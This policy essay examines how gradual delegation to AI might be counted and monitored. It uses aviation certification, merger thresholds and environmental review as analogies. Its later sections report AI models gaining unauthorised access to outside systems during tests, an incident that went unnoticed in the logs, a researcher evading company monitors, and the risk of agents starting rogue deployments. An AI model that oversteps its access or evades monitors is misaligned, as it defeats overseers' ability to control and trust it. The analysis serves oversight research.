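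US rules set two thresholds for such changes. The higher one is in *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, part of the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations). It requires a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA has to check almost the whole aircraft again. The lower one determines which safety standards apply. Under the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, a change and the areas it affects must normally meet current standards. The maker can use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or that meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little safety. Areas the change doesn't affect can also stay under the older standards. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the earlier approval.

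On paper, this is already a cumulative rule, because the FAA has to consider each change together with all previous relevant ones. The agency introduced the rule in 2000, eighteen years before the first crash. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that it did so because incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product".

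After the crashes, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators examined the approval as the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, which handled separate changes effectively but did not adequately address cumulative effects. The FAA's guidance on when a maker needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the pilots. FAA officials also disagreed about how to apply the rule.

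Another weakness was that the rule covered a change and anything it affected, but not anything that could affect the change. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not altered the sensor, and MCAS did not affect it, so the review did not cover it, even though a false reading could now cause MCAS to push the nose down. Similarly, when a company connects an unchanged AI model to its payment system, the model's errors can have new effects.

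### How MCAS grew

MCAS began as a fix for a narrow problem. Without it, the MAX risked failing the FAA's handling standards in tight turns at high speed. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because the company already had a version of it on a military tanker.

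During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. A stabiliser has less effect in slower airflow, so it has to move further. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the maximum distance MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation roughly quadrupled, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared the revisions of the software's requirements with the safety work that Boeing had documented.

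| Revision | What it covered | Documented safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | High speed only, as on the tanker | Yes |
| D | Low speed added during flight tests | None found |
| E | The version in the certified aircraft | None found |

Boeing stopped at Revision C because it considered high speed the critical condition and decided that adding low speeds did not require a new assessment. Its analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. Boeing examined only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. That combination was already rated catastrophic, the highest rating, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never examined what a false reading from one sensor would do in an aircraft with MCAS, although one failure is much more likely than two together.

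Boeing also relied on pilots to respond correctly within four seconds, with one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The original limit of 0.6 degrees would have stopped MCAS after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to act, but with a limit of 2.5 degrees it could run for about nine seconds.

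The reviewers found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. Its three-second part dates from at least the 1960s, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A study by Casner found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the fault. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots probably watched them less closely, but the assumption stayed the same. A review of each new aircraft could easily miss this risk from creeping delegation.

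Boeing also concluded that several activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. If they didn't, the movements would add up. The FAA (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue in the summary of its review, and the repeated commands as the second.

The reliability target was also less strict than it looked. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as "hazardous", so its probability had to be below one in ten million. But Boeing put the chance of the aircraft flying in the relevant conditions at one in 1,000, so the system itself could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass. The reviewers said this was not a standard use of the guidance. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the target would have been one in a billion.

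### The second handover

The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer do some certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA calls this delegation, although the work goes to people, not a machine. Most aviation regulators do the same, because manufacturers employ far more specialists than any regulator can.

At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules, and it delegated more of them as the project went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes.

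The reviewers did not think delegating a large share of the work was unsafe, as long as the FAA stayed involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for testing it. Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents and presented parts of it to different groups of officials. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had to try to settle questions inside the company before taking them to the FAA's experts, and there were signs of undue pressure on these employees. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

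Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft while the FAA was handing Boeing the job of checking the software, and each handover made the other more dangerous.

### Concealment, cost and one sensor

Another explanation of the crashes puts much less weight on small steps. A report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency at Boeing, "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and pressure to keep production moving. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but other sources support much of its criticism. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) took the international review's main message to be that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately.

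The clearest example is the pilots' manual. Somebody removed the description of MCAS from the draft during certification, and as a result the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

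Boeing also had money at stake. It designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without training in a simulator, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines. Drawing attention to MCAS could have led to a requirement for simulator training.

Software that can push an airliner's nose down should not depend on one sensor, whether the aircraft is new or a derivative. The MAX had two sensors, and comparing them is an old technique. Boeing instructed its engineers to remove a hazard, or add protections against it, before relying on the pilot. A different threshold probably would not have helped if Boeing had kept the same design and told the FAA just as little.

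The parallel with creeping delegation is also weaker because MCAS changed in only a few steps. Most of the change came when Boeing extended it to low speeds and roughly quadrupled how far it could move the stabilizer. A rule requiring a new safety assessment whenever software gained that much control would have applied, provided that somebody reported the increase. Boeing's engineers also knew about each revision, whereas a programmer who clicks "don't ask again" may not know how many others are doing the same.

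Still, the two explanations overlap. Boeing's technical pilots mainly concealed from the FAA the extension of MCAS to low speeds, which was the last big step. The thresholds also gave Boeing a reason to make its changes look small, much as the export limits gave Nvidia a reason to design chips just below them. And concealment from the FAA doesn't explain why Boeing's own analysts failed to reopen the assessment. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor was probably the most direct cause of the crashes, but piecemeal review helps explain why nobody at Boeing or the FAA caught it.

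### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each company employee who does certification work on its behalf and bars companies from interfering with that work. The FAA can't delegate safety findings on critical design features until it has validated the assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

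The law mainly required the FAA to reconsider its rules on amended certificates with other regulators. They considered a time limit on amending old certificates. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) reports that a study by the research organisation MITRE advised against this and that the regulators agreed. They instead proposed comparing the new version with the design as first certified to decide whether the maker needs a new certificate. Makers had usually compared it with the version they were changing, so a series of moderate changes might never reach the threshold.

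An advisory committee made up largely of manufacturers said it was "generally not in favor" of a separate reference design, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024). It warned that many existing aircraft were already near or over the proposed threshold. But it accepted that the FAA should add earlier changes to a new one when deciding whether the new one is significant. In its example, if a manufacturer increases an aircraft's maximum weight by 9% and later by another 10%, the FAA evaluates the second increase as 19%. The total resets whenever the manufacturer brings the affected area up to current standards.

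For a new airliner certificate, the committee proposed that a design should have to meet at least three of five criteria:

1. A different main configuration, such as engines moved from the tail to the wings.
2. A large change in the airframe, such as a wing more than 30% bigger or a fuselage more than 40% longer.
3. An accumulation of changes to critical systems that extensively alters their architecture or the way the crew works with them.
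4. A different type of engine.
5. An increase of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

MCAS alone would have met at most one of these criteria. The MAX as a whole would probably have met the second and fifth, because its maximum take-off weight is more than 60% above that of the 1967 original and its wing is more than a third larger. Half a century of new electronics might have satisfied the third. If regulators had compared the MAX with the first 737, Boeing could therefore have needed a new certificate, which would have involved a much fuller review of how MCAS, the sensor and the crew worked together. But the committee also wanted manufacturers to be able to register a later version as a new reference design, and changes would then be compared with that version instead.

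None of this is in force yet. The FAA had aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. In July 2026 the committee was still recommending definitions, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). In August the regulation still had its old test for a significant change. A related reform, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), did update the requirements for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls, 23 years after an advisory group had recommended new ones.

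One of the July recommendations fits MCAS better than any percentage count. The committee wants manufacturers to recheck which parts of an aircraft a change affects as the design develops, not just at the start. Under such a rule, Boeing would probably have had to re-examine the sensor after flight tests led it to make MCAS more powerful.

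## Rules that add small steps together: mergers and environmental review

Aviation regulators are still working out how to add up changes to an aircraft. Competition regulators have a similar problem with companies that grow by buying one small rival after another. Since January 2026, Australia has had a rule that adds such purchases together. The question came up much earlier in environmental law, where the EU's top court held in 1999 that Ireland had broken EU law by setting size thresholds that ignored the combined effect of small projects.

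### Australia's three-year count

Between 2017 and 2022 Petstock, Australia's second-largest specialty pet retailer, bought many businesses without telling the national competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which no law required it to do. The regulator later had serious concerns that four of the purchases had broken competition law, and Petstock agreed to sell 41 shops and 25 veterinary hospitals. In the ACCC's *Woolworths acquisition of controlling interest in Petstock not opposed*, the regulator's head complained that the system relied "on the goodwill of businesses".

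Under the new system, a buyer must notify the regulator of any purchase over a threshold and wait for approval or a waiver. The table gives the main thresholds from ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*, all based on yearly revenue in Australia.

| Size of the buyer | Threshold for one purchase | Threshold for three years of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and target together have at least A$200 million | Target has at least A$50 million | Targets have at least A$50 million in total |
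| Buyer's group has at least A$500 million | Target has at least A$10 million | Targets have at least A$10 million in total |

Suppose a pathology company with A$300 million in revenue buys three laboratory businesses in two years, with revenues of A$20 million, A$18 million and A$15 million. Each is far below A$50 million, so none would need notification on its own. The first two total A$38 million, and the company can complete both without notifying the regulator. The third brings the total to A$53 million, so the company has to notify the regulator and wait for a decision. Although the first two deals are already complete, the regulator considers the combined effect of three years of purchases when it decides on the third, according to the law firm Carter Newell's *Mandatory merger notifications*.

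A longer example in the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) shows what happens after a buyer crosses the threshold. The combined revenue of the businesses bought by ScanCo, an invented company, reaches A$50 million with its fifth purchase. ScanCo then has to notify the regulator of a sixth, even though that business has only A$4 million in revenue. By 2028 the three oldest purchases are more than three years old and no longer count. ScanCo has to notify the regulator of its next large purchase only because it brings the remaining total back to A$51 million.

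Under the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2026), purchases by connected companies count together, so a buyer can't avoid notification by spreading them across its subsidiaries. The regulator can also disregard any scheme set up for that purpose.

A patient buyer can still stay below the threshold. If the pathology company bought a business with A$16 million in revenue slightly less often than once a year, no three-year period would contain more than three purchases, or A$48 million. After ten purchases it would have added A$160 million in revenue without a notification. Targets with less than A$2 million in revenue don't count, so buying 50 businesses with A$1.9 million each would add another A$95 million. The rule against avoidance schemes might apply to a company that did this on purpose, but not to one that happened to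 grow at that pace.

These gaps exist partly because reviews are expensive. A standard notification costs A$56,800 in fees alone, and the regulator could not realistically examine every sale of a corner shop. But the government dropped the revenue thresholds for Coles and Woolworths, which together have 67% of the country's supermarket sales, so they have to notify the regulator of every purchase of a supermarket business, however small.

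The system is less than a year old, so it is too early to say whether it has changed what companies buy.

### Peat, trees and sheep in Ireland

A 1985 EU directive requires an environmental assessment before the authorities approve a project that is likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location. For some kinds of project, governments could set thresholds to decide which ones needed an assessment. Ireland set its threshold for peat extraction at 50 hectares.

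The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), in Commission v Ireland, describes peat extraction at Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary. Extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, without an environmental assessment. No one asked whether the project needed one until 1996, when it already covered more than 50 hectares. That same year, the European Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve this bog and its neighbour.

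Peat extraction means draining the bog, which dries out the mosses that form the peat, and the damage is irreversible. New machinery had made small-scale extraction profitable, and Ireland had at least 49 peat producers. Ireland didn't dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed.

The Commission gave a second example from the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, where farmers had bulldozed rock and scrub to make pasture. A survey found 59 newly cleared sites totaling 256 hectares. The average site was just over four hectares, while the threshold was 100. Ireland replied that the total was still less than 1% of the Burren.

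Ireland also argued that nobody had proved developers were abusing the thresholds, and that assessments would cost so much that rural people could no longer cut turf for their own fires. The cost is a fair concern that applies to most proposals for reviewing small steps. But the Court judged the wording of the Irish rules, not their results. The directive is meant to prevent damage, so the Commission did not have to wait for damage before it sued.

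The Court then held that a threshold exempting practically all projects of some type is lawful only if those projects, "viewed as a whole", are unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland's thresholds for peat, tree planting and land clearance failed this test because a developer could split one project into several, or many developers could work side by side. They also failed because they were based only on size, although a small project on sensitive land can do a lot of harm.

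This is a useful test for any threshold trigger. Each of the hypothetical insurer's ten handovers of 1,900 claims may be harmless, but somebody should ask whether handing over all 19,000 is harmless.

Ireland already had a cumulative rule for tree planting. It required an assessment above 70 hectares, counting any adjoining land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The Court objected that different developers could each stay below 70 hectares on neighbouring land. Ten of them could plant almost 700 hectares without an assessment, because the rule counted each applicant's planting separately even though the damage depended on the place. Australia's merger rule has much the same weakness if several buyers each take over a few small firms in one industry, although the regulator can still examine the larger deals.

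The Commission lost the part of the case in which it complained that intensive sheep grazing was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. Ireland answered that it would be absurd to make a farmer ask permission for every increase in the flock, particularly on land that several farmers share. The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown "in an unrestrained fashion", but found that the Commission had not shown this farming to be a "project" under the directive.

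The growth of sheep flocks is probably the closest parallel to creeping delegation in the case. A flock grows by a few animals at a time, just as a programmer lets a coding agent run a few more commands without asking. A rule that adds up projects can't count this kind of growth, because it never takes the form of a project.

Ireland's 2001 regulations, summarised by Land Portal, lowered its thresholds for peat and tree planting. In June 2026, nearly 27 years after the judgment, the Commission announced that it was taking Ireland back to court over peat. Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that enforcement had stopped some operators on private sites above 50 hectares, but that significant cutting continued without permission or assessment, especially on smaller sites. According to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026), commercial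 operators export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million, without the required permits. Lowering the thresholds was not enough, because local authorities didn't enforce the new rules.

### What a cumulative rule needs

The two cases suggest four requirements:

1. A common unit, such as revenue or hectares, so that different steps can go into one total.
2. A time window, which was three years both for Australian mergers and for Irish tree planting.
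3. An identifiable actor whose steps count together.
4. A record of past steps.

Some AI rules have met all four. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added up the performance of the chips each country imported, the EU compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used to train the original, and Anthropic's old policy required new tests after six months of accumulated improvements. These rules add up computing power or changes to a model, but not the work that people delegate to AI.

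For delegation, the actor would usually be the company that uses the AI system. But the steps often come from employees who change a setting or stop reading what they approve, and their managers may never hear of it. Counting each company's steps separately would also miss the combined effect of twenty insurers that each automate a little, as with the Irish foresters.

Small delegations to AI are harder to record than company purchases. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Australia's new mandatory merger control regime* advises companies to keep a rolling log of the past three years' purchases, which is easy enough when each purchase has a contract. An insurer's software can record every claim it decides, but it can't easily record whether an employee who clicked "approve" had read the file.

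A rolling window also works poorly for delegation. Claims that the insurer handed over four years ago may matter more now than they did then, because the people who used to decide them may have left or forgotten how. A count of delegation should probably start from a fixed date. Aviation regulators proposed something similar, which was to compare a new version of an aircraft with the design as first certified.

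### Looking for a unit of delegation

The unit is the hardest of the four, because delegated decisions vary far more than dollars or hectares do. Revenues can be added together whoever earned them, so A$20 million and A$18 million make A$38 million. Hectares can be added just as easily, although the Court pointed out that some matter much more than others and suggested setting different thresholds for different kinds of land.

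The most natural unit is a decision made without review, and it would work fairly well for the insurer. If the insurer had to carry out a full review whenever the number of unreviewed claims per month had risen by 5,000 since the last full review, its third step of 1,900 would bring the increase to 5,700 and trigger a review.

But the count treats a late refund and a refused operation as equal. The insurer could weight each claim by the money at stake, so that ten claims of $400,000 would count for slightly more than 19,000 claims of $200. Weighting by money doesn't help a hospital that lets an AI system decide which patients a doctor sees first. The count also needs a definition of one decision, because an agent that pays 500 invoices in a single run could be counted as making one decision or 500. It needs an honest definition of "review" too. A simple count would treat the dangerous commands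 that Anthropic's paid testers clicked through as reviewed, and an insurer could bring its total down to zero by telling someone to click through the files.

Another possible unit is a system that an AI agent can change, such as a payment system or a customer database. Companies already keep lists of who has access to what, so part of the record exists. The count would also rise as soon as an agent gained access, before anything went wrong.

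However, one payroll system may matter more than 20 test websites, and a company that merged 20 systems into one platform would cut its count from 20 to one without reducing the agent's access. Access to one system can also open up others, such as when the agent can edit the code that runs them. The bigger problem is that a lot of delegation involves no access. If an AI system only recommends which claims to refuse, it can't change anything directly, so the count is zero even if the staff always agree. Lenders' credit-scoring algorithms started out as this kind of "decision-support tool".

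The share of work that no person could take back comes closest to the danger in the gradual disempowerment argument, because it measures whether people could still reverse their delegations. It is also the hardest to measure, because the only convincing test is to switch the system off for a while and see whether the staff can cope, which is expensive and could harm customers. Without that test, the company would have to guess, and it has an obvious reason to guess low. The measure also fails for work that people never did, such as checking millions of card payments a day for fraud. It would count that work because nobody could do it by hand, even though nobody has lost the ability to do it.

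Worse, you can't work out this share by adding up steps. Suppose the insurer keeps enough trained staff to decide 2,000 claims a month by hand. It could take back any one of its ten handovers of 1,900 claims, so each looks fully reversible. But if it tried to take back all 20,000 claims that the system now decides, its staff couldn't handle 18,000 of them, or 90%. The same thing can happen across an industry if every insurer plans to rehire the same few retired claims handlers in an emergency.

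Of these units, unreviewed decisions seem the most usable, but only within one kind of work. Australia's merger rule similarly adds together only businesses that mainly deal in the same or competing goods and services, so petrol stations count with other petrol stations but not with a convenience store. An insurance regulator could count the value of claims that insurers decide without human review, and leave hospital regulators to find their own unit. For a few uses in which a single mistake could be disastrous, regulators could require notice of every handover, as Australia does for supermarkets. But nobody would then be adding up delegation across the whole economy, which is the total that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

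## Continuous monitoring: how it works, what it costs and what it misses

A cumulative rule works only if somebody records each step and adds it to a total. Continuous monitoring regularly measures a system in use, whether or not it has crossed a threshold, and doesn't need changes to come in separate steps. If the hypothetical insurer measures every month how many errors its staff miss, it can see the number rise, whether because a manager handed over another 1,900 claims or because tired employees stopped reading the files.

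Every measurement varies by chance, so a slow rise can look like a run of bad luck. Factories had this problem long before AI companies did, and statisticians found a fairly good solution.

### The cumulative sum test

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page described a test for noticing that a production process has drifted. It keeps a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the newest measurement, in standard deviations above its normal level. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical size of the chance variation.) The test subtracts the allowance k every period so that small, harmless movements don't build up. The score can't fall below zero, so a good year can't offset the bad months that follow it. When the score exceeds a limit, h, the test raises an alarm.

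Suppose a measure rises to one standard deviation above normal and stays there, with no chance variation. A rule that reacts only at three standard deviations will never trigger. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the score grows by half a point each period. It reaches 5 in period 10 and sets off the alarm in period 11, when it rises to 5.5.

If readings vary by chance, one will eventually cross the fixed threshold and trigger an alarm. The statistics software maker JMP gives the average number of periods each method takes to raise an alarm.

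| True shift, in standard deviations | Fixed line at 3 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

If the insurer measures monthly, the fixed line would take nearly four years to catch a shift of one standard deviation, while the cumulative sum would take about ten months and give slightly fewer false alarms. The fixed line is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, the kind of jump OpenAI saw in hacking ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A company can run both tests on the same data at almost no extra cost.

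A plot of the sum also helps show when the change began. In an example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sums stay near zero for the first seven groups of measurements and climb from the eighth, when the average rose. An insurer with such a plot would know which month's changes to look at first.

The false-alarm figures are for tests that detect falls as well as rises. For the fixed line, SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives a reading that varies only by chance a 0.00135 probability of landing beyond the line on each side. That makes 0.0027 in total, or one false alarm in about 370 readings. Testing only for rises would roughly halve the number of false alarms from either method.

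If a company tracks 100 unrelated measures and each gives one false alarm in 465 months on average, it should expect a false alarm about every five months. If it takes readings daily instead of monthly, it should expect one about every five days. People who get that many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms unread, as they do with a coding agent's approval prompts.

The insurer also has to choose what to measure. Rechecking 1,000 files at ten minutes each would take one employee about a month. If 50 uncaught errors are hidden among 20,000 files, that check will find two or three, too few to show a trend. Planting errors gives much more information for the money. Suppose staff see 200 planted errors a month and normally miss 5% of them. The standard deviation is then about 1.5 percentage points, so a fixed line would sit at a miss rate of nearly 10%. The cumulative sum would catch a lasting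 rise to 6.5% in about ten months.

### When the normal level keeps changing

The test assumes that the normal level is known and stable, and that one month's chance variation is unrelated to the next month's. Data on AI use violate all three assumptions.

Even the cumulative sum can miss a steady climb if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose a measure climbs by 0.1 standard deviations a month, again without chance variation. If the baseline stays at the original level, the cumulative sum raises an alarm in month 15, and a line at three standard deviations triggers in month 31. But if an analyst keeps resetting the baseline to the previous month's level, each reading is only 0.1 standard deviations above it. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum stays at zero however far the measure climbs.

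A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Before June 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people did. By mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). A test with a baseline from the spring would have raised an alarm almost at once and kept raising it. The alarm would have been correct, but people at OpenAI already knew that agent use was growing.

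New models, holidays and changes in who uses a tool can also push several months' readings in the same direction. The test treats such a run as drift, so it would raise more false alarms than the table suggests.

The test is therefore more useful for quantities that should stay flat as delegation grows. The insurer expects its AI system to decide more claims, but it should not accept its staff missing a larger share of the errors. Similarly, engineers should not take longer to notice that an agent has broken something, and a team should still be able to work for a day without the system.

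### Measures of automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures for AI companies that are automating their own research. They want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people review as much as before, because agents produce more work to review and mistakes in it may matter more. It can also shrink, because agents leave detailed logs that can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and they may come to make fewer errors than people.

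The table lists six of the measures with the paper's own ratings.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High | Researchers may understate AI's role |
| How researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours don't reveal attention |
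| Defects in AI-generated work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | The count leaves out attempts that nobody notices |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Staged attempts may not resemble real ones |
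| Number and performance of human researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | People may become more valuable until the last tasks are automated |

Sorting defects by level of review comes closest to measuring the insurer's uncaught errors. If code that people only skim has no more defects than code they read closely, the company is probably also reviewing too much. But staff presumably skim the easy changes, so a fair comparison would require assigning the level of review at random. The measure is also among the harder ones to collect, because companies would have to label which parts of each output an AI system wrote and agree on what counts as a defect.

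Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with simpler data, including a list of the actions that AI systems may take and the human approval each one needs. Such a list would record formal delegation well but miss informal delegation, because an engineer who approves every request without reading it would still be listed as a human check.

No measure is reliable alone, so the paper recommends reading them together. If AI takes part in more major decisions while defects in its work also increase, a company has much more reason to worry than if only one of these changes. However, the paper doesn't test whether the measures would have given warning of any real problem.

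### OpenAI's task figures

OpenAI has started to publish some data of this kind. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

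The success rate doubled in seven months, an average rise of a little over three percentage points a month. A manager comparing one month with the next might not think a change that small worth discussing. This is a good argument for publishing the whole series instead of announcing only when the rate passes some milestone.

However, the success rate mostly measures what agents can do with the tasks people choose to give them. It doesn't measure how many tasks researchers delegated or how carefully they checked the results. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rate would understate the agents' progress. In the September data, another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors the agent missed.

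Some of OpenAI's less polished figures are more informative about delegation. From February to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so people were still steering the longer work. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. But researchers posted fewer questions to a main internal support channel as they began asking agents instead, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This saves everyone time, but people also learn how the systems work in such sessions, and nobody would have reviewed the decision to skip one.

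OpenAI's usage data also showed that its cyber threshold had mostly moved work to other models. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for the affected type of training fell by 59.2% on Astra-class models. It rose by 17.2% on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI may have wanted this shift, since the other models were less dangerous, but people who knew only that the company had "paused" work would have overestimated how much it had slowed.

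### Logs and the people who read them

Anthropic's internal plan goes further than tracking totals. Under the heading "eyes on everything", the company aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by both employees and models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews what agents have already done from controls that can block an action before it happens, such as reviews of code changes.

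An organisation can have a record of an incident without knowing that the incident happened. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found only in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

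Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The logs made this search possible, but they had contained evidence of the January incident for about seven months before anyone saw it. Anthropic made the discovery because it needed to show the data to an outsider.

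A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The simplest protection is to send the monitor a known test case every day and raise an alarm if it doesn't respond.

### Outside assessors

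METR has tried assessing whole companies at intervals instead of one model at each release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

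METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nonetheless thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors could also read their reasoning.

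Company-wide reviews every few months are better suited to catching gradual delegation than pre-release tests are. If the assessors ask about access as well as ability, a review can detect that staff have given an old model more access, which a test of a new model can't. METR considers such reviews much more promising than assessments of a single model for judging the risk of misalignment. It has experience with both, but it also has an interest in companies commissioning more of this work.

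In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the argument in Anthropic's Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version.

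The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, although it removed nothing. If limited abilities were what kept the risk low, keeping it low will depend more on monitoring as models improve. Readers of the report's public version would have had an overly favourable view of how ready the monitoring was.

Since then, assessors have gained better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It said it could require narrow redactions but not veto their reports. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

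Apollo Research is one of those groups, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out what such evaluators should check. It breaks "we monitor our agents" into six separate claims. For example, a company should be able to show that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that it has grounds to trust them. An outsider can test each of these. Testing the coverage claim alone would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when its monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

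### Monitoring duties in EU law

The EU already requires some monitoring. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of top-tier general-purpose models must assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, commit to keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release and to give suitable outside evaluators access to the model.

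A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit or sort job applications. The provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and an organisation that uses it must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement is unusually relevant to creeping delegation because it addresses the possibility that a person is present but not checking.

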